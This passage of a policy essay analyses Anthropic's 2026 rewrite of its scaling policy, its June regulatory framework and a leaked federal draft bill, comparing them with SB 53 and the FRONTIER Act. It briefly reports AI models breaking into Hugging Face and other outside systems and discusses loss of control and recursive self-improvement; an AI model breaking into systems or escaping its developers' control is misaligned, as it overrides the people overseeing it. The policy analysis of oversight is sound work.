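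If a model crosses the last threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and it can't yet show that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have contained the risk and it hasn't matched them. It makes no such promise for a close race with a careless rival. The public would probably most want a promise then, but Anthropic believes a pause would do little good because the rival would set the pace of development.

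The company can still start or end a pause whenever it likes. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

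### The reasons and the criticism

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had called its own highest security level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

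An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had let people rely on the old promise. Mowshowitz collected several of their comments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he had never believed the policy. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026, and that the new commitments offered more transparency that outsiders could verify.

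Mowshowitz thought Anthropic deserved credit for admitting the change in advance, but he also thought the company had made future cooperation harder, including between companies and governments. GovAI's writers were quite negative at first and became more positive. They preferred an honest retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep, partly because the old policy had discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. They still worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

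The change also reversed part of the original plan for turning company policies into law, in which companies would try out precautions before governments required them. For its hardest precautions, Anthropic now wanted collective rules first. A legislature that wanted to require Level 4 security couldn't cite Anthropic's policy as proof that a company can afford it.

### What SB 53 could and could not do

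Anthropic dropped the promise 54 days after SB 53 took effect, so the rewritten policy is a useful test of laws that rely on companies' published frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said the bill would make companies "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate compliance framework, so the law required almost nothing of the company in February. Anthropic had no duty under the law to publish or justify the rewritten policy, but it did both on the day the policy took effect.

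If Anthropic had instead used its scaling policy as its legal framework, the February announcement would have satisfied the law's rule on changes, and the Attorney General could not have rejected Anthropic's reasons. He could have sought a penalty for breaking the promise before it was deleted, but not for deleting it.

So the public learned of the change because Anthropic chose to explain it. SB 53 could still force a more secretive company to publish a new framework, which would be useful. But the damage here came from losing the promise, and publicizing the change didn't prevent that.

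The European Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to hold back a model with unacceptable risks even when rivals are careless. Anthropic had signed the Code, so changing its own policy could not remove this obligation for models it offers in Europe.

California could have copied this rule, or required approval before a company weakened its framework. Requiring approval would have given companies another reason to promise less, and Anthropic might not have put a pause in its policy. A duty in the statute avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what a company is willing to promise.

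### From the rewrite to a proposed law

In March, GovAI argued that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company had to push harder for strong regulation if competition was the central problem. Anthropic had already set a goal in the first roadmap of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of rules that would become stricter as risks grew. In July, it counted the Advanced AI Framework, published on June 10, as fulfilling that goal.

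Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government. It covers only very large developers and four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Each developer would test its models for all four risks and publish a summary of the results. It would also publish and follow a safety framework, and certify to a government agency every year that it was complying. It would publish a system card whenever a generally available model was materially more capable than earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. At least every six months, it would publish a risk report on the models it offers to others and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The public version should contain enough of the reasoning for readers to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone who had seen everything.

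An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted reports, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. It could not have a financial interest in the developer. To stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, and an industry fund could pay them.

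This is weaker than the test before every release that Amodei recommended to the Senate in 2023. The evaluator would review the latest risk report, so a model released in January, just after a report, might not be covered until July. The developer would have to publish a system card in January, but it might not have been checked by anyone outside the company.

Anthropic's proposal would require developers to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test those defenses regularly, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. The protection would have to match the consequences of a breach, but Anthropic did not specify a security level.

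**Incidents and whistleblowers.** The June 2026 proposal would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, which is not the case under SB 53. Loss of control would still count only if someone died or was injured, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that summer would have raised much the same doubts as it did in California. Both employees and contractors could raise concerns through anonymous channels, although Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to leave contractors out.

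**Penalties.** Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic gave no percentage. At 1%, the imaginary company with $3 billion in revenue could be fined $30 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. The listed violations are failing to run required evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents. The list does not cover a company's failure to follow its own framework if the company admits it, although SB 53 penalizes that failure.

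The second half of the document covers ways to make society harder to attack, including screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling respirators for essential workers, and funding a system that could handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws. These measures would help against dangerous models from any developer, including developers too small for the rest of the law to cover.

### How the government could block a model

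Anthropic was least definite about the power to block models. It wanted some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but offered a menu of options and said policymakers could start with a lighter version. In the main option, an agency could act if:

- a developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- its evaluator was unqualified or not sufficiently independent;
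- the evaluator lacked enough time or access;
- the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

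Several safeguards could limit this power. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with temporary measures for imminent dangers. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions quickly in court. Anthropic had a recent reason to want protection from unequal treatment. According to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026), the government had put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

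The imaginary company that tests for biological weapons risk with a short quiz could still do so under Anthropic's proposal, which sets no standard for tests. But an evaluator with access to the model would probably discover that the model helps novices make such weapons, and would publish that finding. The agency could then ask a court to fine the company and stop its next release. Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's 2025 outline would have that result.

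The June proposal works less well when the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's own biology tests. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, a developer has to make a strong argument that its model is safe, so a developer that can't tell whether its model is safe fails the standard. The June proposal instead requires a finding of significant risk before the agency can act on that ground. A cautious evaluator might treat serious uncertainty as a significant risk, but the proposal doesn't require it.

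Using a company's own risk assessment against it also gives the company a reason to understate the risk. Anthropic can be candid in its voluntary Risk Reports partly because admitting high risk triggers no penalty. If the same admission could stop its next release, its lawyers would want to soften the wording. GovAI described a similar incentive under the old scaling policy. The outside evaluator would reduce the problem, since a second opinion makes an understated report easier to spot.

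### How much of the proposal came from Anthropic's own policy

The comparison below uses the July 2026 version of the scaling policy.

| June 2026 proposal | Closest part of the scaling policy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Four risk categories | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks |
| Safety framework with yearly certification | The policy itself, with a roughly yearly outside review of procedures | The proposal replaces outside review of compliance with the company's word |
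| Risk report at least every six months | Risk Report every three to six months | The policy also weighs risks against benefits |
| System cards | Published analysis of significantly more capable models | Small |
| Regular independent evaluation | Outside review in narrow cases or at the Trust's request | The proposal is much broader |
| Security program, with findings reported to an agency | ASL-3 protections and roadmap goals | The policy involves no agency |
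| Incident reports within 15 days | No counterpart | Similar to SB 53 |
| Whistleblower channels for employees and contractors | Anonymous reporting for staff | The proposal names contractors |
| Penalties scaled to revenue | No counterpart | |
| Power to block or restrict models | Promises to delay in two situations | The government could act against the company's wishes |
| Limits on the agency and on preemption | No counterpart | |

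Anthropic's practice was clearly the model for the risk reports and their outside review. Under both documents, the reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous it is, and whether its main claims are right. Both give the same examples of secrets the reviewer must keep, including a model's architecture, cost and size. Anthropic had introduced this system only in February and was still running pilots of outside review, so it was asking Congress to require something it had barely tried. The 2025 outline, by contrast, had mostly described long-standing practices.

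Anthropic based other parts of the proposal on existing state law. It recommended the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, which had grown partly out of company policies, and adapted the law's list of critical incidents. The scaling policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework includes them.

The most surprising omission from the June proposal is the policy's list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had said these precautions depended on collective action, which is the usual reason for passing a law, yet the proposal requires neither Level 4 security nor a strong argument for safety. In the policy, Anthropic thought it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' arguments were adequate. Under the proposal, evaluators would publish an opinion, and even the agency could not substitute its own judgment of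 the risk.

### Was this still the 2024 argument?

In its announcement, Anthropic attributed the change mostly to the speed of AI progress. A few years earlier, AI models could barely write code. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic concluded that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

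Greater danger alone doesn't show that disclosure has stopped working. Anthropic's experience before February is better evidence. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that ambiguous test results make a weak case for action, even when published. The rewrite, which the June framework doesn't mention, is further evidence, because a developer that took safety seriously had withdrawn a promise under competitive pressure.

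Anthropic kept much of its 2024 argument. It still called AI evaluation a young discipline, and it still didn't want test methods written into law. But it changed its position on who should judge the results. In 2024 it wanted to let companies decide what their frameworks contained, and Amodei objected to audits based on a vague duty of reasonable care. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted evaluators to decide whether a model posed a "significant risk", a standard about as vague as reasonable care, and it wanted an agency to be able to act on their findings before anyone was hurt.

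Anthropic made the June proposal close to the earliest date at which Amodei had expected stricter rules to make sense, but the supply of evaluators was still not mature. Anthropic acted anyway because, it said, "the cost of waiting for perfect policy is having none during a critical period". Amodei had made much the same argument to the Senate in 2023.

Anthropic can say that premature rules would have done more harm than good in 2024 because the danger was smaller then. That position is consistent, but it means that immature science was never a sufficient reason to reject outside judgment, and Anthropic often treated it as one in its letters to California.

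### A higher price for preemption

In 2025, Amodei was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws. In June 2026, while President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules, Anthropic asked for much more in exchange for preemption. It said Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime met or exceeded "the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, federal law should displace state rules only on the specific functions it covered, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Under the proposal, victims could still sue under state law, and a company could not use its compliance with federal rules as a defense.

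Anthropic's test for preemption is in some tension with the advice that policymakers could begin with a lighter version of the blocking power. A light federal law would presumably fail that test, so the states should keep their full powers until Congress strengthened the law. The framework implies this, but a legislator looking for a compromise could easily quote only the advice about starting light.

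### Reactions from both sides

People who wanted less regulation had the president's support on preemption and could also reuse objections raised in the states. TechNet's complaint that the Illinois auditors would make subjective judgments is stronger against Anthropic's proposal, because the evaluator would estimate the chance of a catastrophe as well as checking whether a company kept its promises. The proposal's limits on the agency address part of this objection, but they don't make the evaluator's estimate more reliable.

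Anthropic's commercial position is another reason for suspicion. Sunil noted that the company had filed for a stock market listing and was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion. A company that large can afford evaluators more easily than a developer just above the revenue threshold. But Anthropic also had more to lose than almost anyone if an agency could stop its next model, so the filing doesn't settle whether the proposal served its interests.

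Press coverage emphasized the power to block models, as in Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026). People who wanted stronger measures could reply that Anthropic had left this part most open. Habryka had already argued in response to the rewritten policy that Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, which goes far beyond the framework.

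By October Anthropic thought the proposal was incomplete. It wrote in its roadmap that the framework focused on deployment, while AI that automates AI research could make progress too fast for safety measures to keep up. It gave itself until January 15, 2027, to publish options for controlling the pace of development or explain why it had decided not to.

The same month, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it translated the June ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In June, Anthropic had said that governments needed more power to block models than any existing proposal in Congress would give them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft might make dangerous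 releases even harder to stop.

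## The leaked draft bill and its aftermath, October to December 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let a court halt a dangerous model only in narrow cases, and it would have overridden much of what California, New York and Illinois had passed. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than a bipartisan bill already in the House. The draft was also weaker in some important respects than Anthropic's own June proposal.

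### The bills already before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, six days before Anthropic released its framework. The 269-page draft had separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would override a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

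Opposition came from both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Axios noted in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

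In July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They limited preemption to outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. But they dropped the three-year limit, so the states would permanently lose power over these subjects. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, had supported the June draft so that the sponsors could improve it. In a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office, he praised the new bill as targeted and praised its uniform standards.

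The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and gives them more duties as they grow. A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

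Under the draft bill, a large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as in California, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for its contents. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company was following the framework. The company would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and loss of control over a model would count as one even if nobody was hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that its models' break-in at Hugging Face was not reportable.

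Penalties can reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a company that ignored its framework for 60 days could owe up to $60 million. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for these penalties, which gives states a role in enforcement in return for losing their own laws.

A very large developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would send its assessments to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Commerce could revoke the license if models the organization had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. These organizations resemble the licensed private regulators that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had proposed. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favored this approach because it keeps detailed technical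 standards out of the statute and can adapt as practices change.

The bill has some serious weaknesses. The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model expected to bring enough medical progress could pass despite a substantial chance of mass deaths. The Under Secretary can raise the bill's size thresholds but not lower them, so couldn't extend the law to cheaper models that became dangerous. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This protection may persuade more organizations to become verifiers, but it leaves the threat of losing their license as their main reason to be careful.

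In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and senators were holding their own talks.

### What Anthropic's draft proposed

Anthropic last edited its draft on September 29, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see the June framework written as a bill.

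| Subject | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an outside evaluator | More than 10^25 FLOP, and more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | More than 10^26 FLOP, and over three years more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | 10^25 FLOP, with a $500 million revenue test |
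| Choice of evaluators | Government could rate them and assign the best at random | Commerce licenses them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Payment | An industry fund could pay | Developer hires the verifier, under conflict-of-interest rules from Commerce | Developer may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
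| Who can block it | An agency, possibly only through a court | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions |
| Length of a block | Until the developer corrects the problem | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | 45 days |
| Updating the rules | Agency reviews who is covered at least once a year | Commerce updates requirements for frameworks and verifiers | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
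| State laws | Preempted only if federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Disclosure, audits and incident reporting preempted | The same, and states can't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

Press coverage concentrated on the size of the disaster a model would have to threaten. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the government could act only if more than 50 people might die or suffer serious injury, or if damage might exceed $1 billion. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) added that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

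But the rival FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for its emergency orders, and the figures in both bills come from California law. The draft also bars any other federal official from suspending a model. FRONTIER has a close counterpart, which makes its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

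The draft differs much more in who makes the decision and on what evidence. It replaced significant risk with imminent risk as the condition for blocking a model, and it made a court's approval compulsory, which was only one option in June. These changes make Cimino's description of the draft as a "translation" of the June ideas hard to accept. The draft also fails Anthropic's own June condition for preemption because it is much weaker than the framework.

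### One dangerous model under the three texts

Suppose the company that tests for biological weapons risk with a short quiz now earns $3 billion a year. Over three years it has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI, so it is large enough for all three texts to apply in full. It is already selling its newest model. An outside evaluator finds that the model guides novices through most of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, and concludes that someone could use it to kill thousands of people at any time.

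Under the June framework, the evaluator publishes this finding. The agency can then seek a fine or block the company's next release until the company fixes the problem. In an extreme case like this one, the agency can also restrict the model already on sale. Anthropic left open whether the agency would have to go to court first, so Congress might have required it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then order the company to suspend the model immediately, without a warning if the danger leaves no time for one. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review this first order unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and an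 executive who willfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

The leaked draft gives the evaluator the same 72 hours to warn Commerce, but Commerce must then petition a federal court and present its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The judge decides every question "without deference" to either, and must consider the harm an order would do to the company, its users and the public. If Commerce wins, the model is off the market for 45 days.

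The company's lawyers would probably challenge Commerce in court to name someone who is about to carry out an attack. Commerce couldn't, because the danger is that any of the model's millions of users might carry one out. FRONTIER also requires an imminent risk, but it lets the Secretary decide whether the risk is imminent, and a court later reviews only whether that decision was arbitrary or unlawful. The imminence requirement would therefore be much harder to meet under Anthropic's draft.

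Self-certification raises the barrier further. No official has checked whether the evaluator is competent, so the company can attack its qualifications as well as its findings. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would have licensed the evaluator. A judge can still find the evaluator's evidence convincing, but owes it no deference.

The judge also has to consider what a halt would cost. If all of this company's revenue came from the model, it would lose about $370 million over 45 days. If there were a 0.5% chance that the model would enable an attack causing $50 billion in damage during that time, the expected damage would be $250 million, and a judge who compared only these sums would leave the model on sale. Most judges would give thousands of deaths more weight than this, but the example shows how the instruction could favor a successful company.

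The comparison changes if the evaluator finds a significant danger that isn't imminent. Under Anthropic's June framework, the agency could still stop the next release. Under FRONTIER, the verifier would recommend corrections and the company would have 14 days to respond in writing. The bill lists no penalty for refusing to make the corrections, although Commerce's regulations would have to say when they are compulsory. Under the leaked draft, the government could not block the model. The June framework was therefore stronger than either bill in this case, which may be the more common one, since evaluators will often find a dangerous ability without knowing of any planned attack.

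### What the critics objected to

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected most to the evaluators. Hashim quotes him predicting that they would "inevitably compete with each other" to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In the example above, the company might have hired an evaluator that accepted the quiz, and Commerce would not have learned of the danger. The draft bans fees that depend on the result, which would prevent the crudest form of this problem, but an evaluator that finds fault can still lose the client the following year.

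Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and was now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it told judges to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The omission may matter less than it seems, because American judges normally weigh the public interest before they grant an injunction. Still, a judge could reasonably conclude that Congress had left out the second harm on purpose.

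Calvin's more serious objection was that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. SB 53 gives California no power to block a model, so at first states would mostly lose whatever they could do under their general laws. The larger loss would come later, because states could not respond to a disaster by giving themselves the power to block models. If the Secretary of Commerce then chose not to go to court, nobody else could act on the catastrophic risk in time.

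Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, criticized the draft's rigidity. She argued that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can develop over time. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could have raised the standard for evaluators or defined an acceptable level of safety. A law that no agency can update also fits poorly with Anthropic's argument since 2024 that rules have to be flexible.

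Hashim found this especially hard to defend because Clark had recently said AI might be able to fully automate its own improvement the following year. He also criticized the timing. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a text from June, before a summer in which AI models broke into outside systems and employees of AI companies warned of disaster. By October, stronger bills had become politically easier to pass, but Anthropic was offering a weaker one. He concluded that the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

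Hashim did think the draft improved on FRONTIER in some places, and praised its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. The draft would also have required far more companies to have an evaluator. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue would need one under Anthropic's draft if its model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but not under FRONTIER. FRONTIER would require only the yearly compliance audit, once the company had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years.

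The draft's wider reach bears on the older charge that Anthropic wants rules that hurt smaller rivals. The draft would burden companies just above its threshold more than FRONTIER's verification system, which would apply only to the largest companies. But its weak requirements for evaluators, which troubled Bullock, would also make evaluators cheap and easy to find, so a smaller company would probably not have to wait long for one. That makes the draft a bad tool for keeping competitors out.

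### Fear of the government

Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself from the government. The company had reason to worry. The government had already put it on a national security blacklist, and an official who can halt a model overnight can also threaten to do so to win an unrelated argument.

FRONTIER's safeguards against this are weaker than they look. The Secretary must give reasons, inform Congress within three days and hold a hearing on request, but can choose the hearing officer. A company with a strong defense could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered its case. Even a short suspension could be very damaging to a developer preparing to go public, as Anthropic was.

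Mowshowitz took the risk of abuse seriously but favored acting first and arguing afterward. He pointed out that the government could already force a model off the market in practice, citing its treatment of Claude Fable 5. He thought that treatment had been improvised and had damaged relations with American allies. He preferred a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

A better law than either bill would let Commerce suspend a model immediately and have a judge review the suspension within a week or so. The public would be protected during the most dangerous days, and an official with a grudge would soon have to produce evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale until Commerce had persuaded a judge.

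### Anthropic's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot. Criticism grew over the following weekend, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Cimino then replied in a long public statement.

He conceded most on preemption, saying that the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said the draft already preserved state laws on whistleblowers, children and liability, and favored the states wherever its meaning was unclear. He also said some members of Congress would not support any bill that didn't limit regulation at the federal or state level.

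That explanation is plausible, and it makes the draft look like an opening bid to reluctant legislators. Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse. A company that circulates a bill tells Congress what it would accept, so legislators who might have gone further could treat Anthropic's text as the most a safety-minded developer wanted. The July 2025 transparency proposal had created the same problem.

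Cimino also said that since 2024, Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. But in June 2025, Amodei was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace the states' own transparency laws, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's account.

He conceded less on blocking models. He wanted courts to act as quickly as they do on urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and to apply "a meaningful standard" because the power could be abused. But he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place, which suggests its ban on action by other officials was narrower than some readers feared.

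Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace hazards. He argued that a factory accident does limited damage, so a court can safely weigh the cost of closing the factory, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Even for workplace hazards, he noted, the government can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer first. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so Commerce would depend largely on that evaluator for the evidence it needed to prove its case.

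Cimino defended the casualty and damage figures by saying they were California's, but said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz thought re-evaluating them had become easier since the summer. In earlier debates, opponents of lower thresholds could describe imaginary cases in which a strict law would punish harmless incidents. The Hugging Face break-in was a real incident that most people would want a law to cover, although it had injured nobody.

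### The Center for AI Safety's statement

A month after the leak, on November 18, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center's affiliated Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047. According to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had dropped in February.

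The accusation was mainly about Anthropic's conduct, but it also affects how legislators should treat the company's advice. For three years Anthropic had offered its own practice as evidence of what a law could require. If that practice is unsafe, a law modeled on it would be too weak. The signatures are less useful as a guide to what legislators should do instead, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and these groups would not agree on a bill.

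### Amodei's five principles

Amodei was already asking for more than the leaked draft contained. In September, about the time Anthropic was finishing the draft, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He wanted evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of development, and talks with China alongside continued export controls. Cimino said these ideas were too new to put into the draft.

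On November 30, Amodei published a sequel with what he called an early outline of possible legislation. It has five principles:

- risk assessment requirements;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors without people controlling the process;
- pacing the frontier of AI development as a whole.

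The first two had been part of the June framework. Embedded evaluators would go further than its outside reviews, because someone who works in the company every day can notice a problem that a report leaves out. They could also fix one of the leaked draft's worst defects by giving the government much better evidence of what happens inside a company, provided the law lets them report what they find and doesn't let the developer choose lenient evaluators. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by then. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

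The last two principles were a larger change. Every earlier proposal from Anthropic dealt with whether a particular model was safe enough. A speed limit would restrict how fast a developer could improve its models, even if each one passed its tests. It would be difficult to write into law, because a legislature would have to decide how to measure progress and how much of the research AI systems may do. But no single company could keep to such a limit for long while its competitors ignored it, so the case for legislation is stronger here than it is for published frameworks.

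Amodei also treated federal law as a minimum. This departed from the October draft, which would have replaced state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents with federal law. If Congress set only a minimum, Illinois could keep its yearly audits and California could respond to the next incident with a stricter law. Companies would then have to deal with differences between states, which both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft were meant to prevent.

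In early December, according to a page on the news site Digg, Amodei went further than Cimino had and admitted that the draft's preemption text was too broad. He also said he had not read it, which would explain why the draft fits so badly with what he was writing at the time. The draft could still have done harm, because congressional offices had received it as Anthropic's position and could have copied its language into a bill. It was strange for the chief executive to leave the preemption clause to others, since it was the clause most likely to do lasting damage if it was wrong.

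Some critics of the draft welcomed the new essay but were not satisfied by it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called it a step in the right direction. But he thought making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiated one. Amodei had written that a pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

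### Where legislation stood in early December

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. If both chambers do not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers. They may want a stronger bill with less preemption, given how quickly the House Democratic Commission on AI turned against the June draft. But President Trump would have to sign it unless two thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto, and he has been pressing Congress to preempt state AI laws. A compromise would probably have to include some preemption, so the wording that Anthropic promised to rewrite could still matter a lot.

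The states will also be in a stronger position. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets. Any federal bill that displaces them will remove rules that companies already follow, and legislators will be able to compare it with three laws in force.
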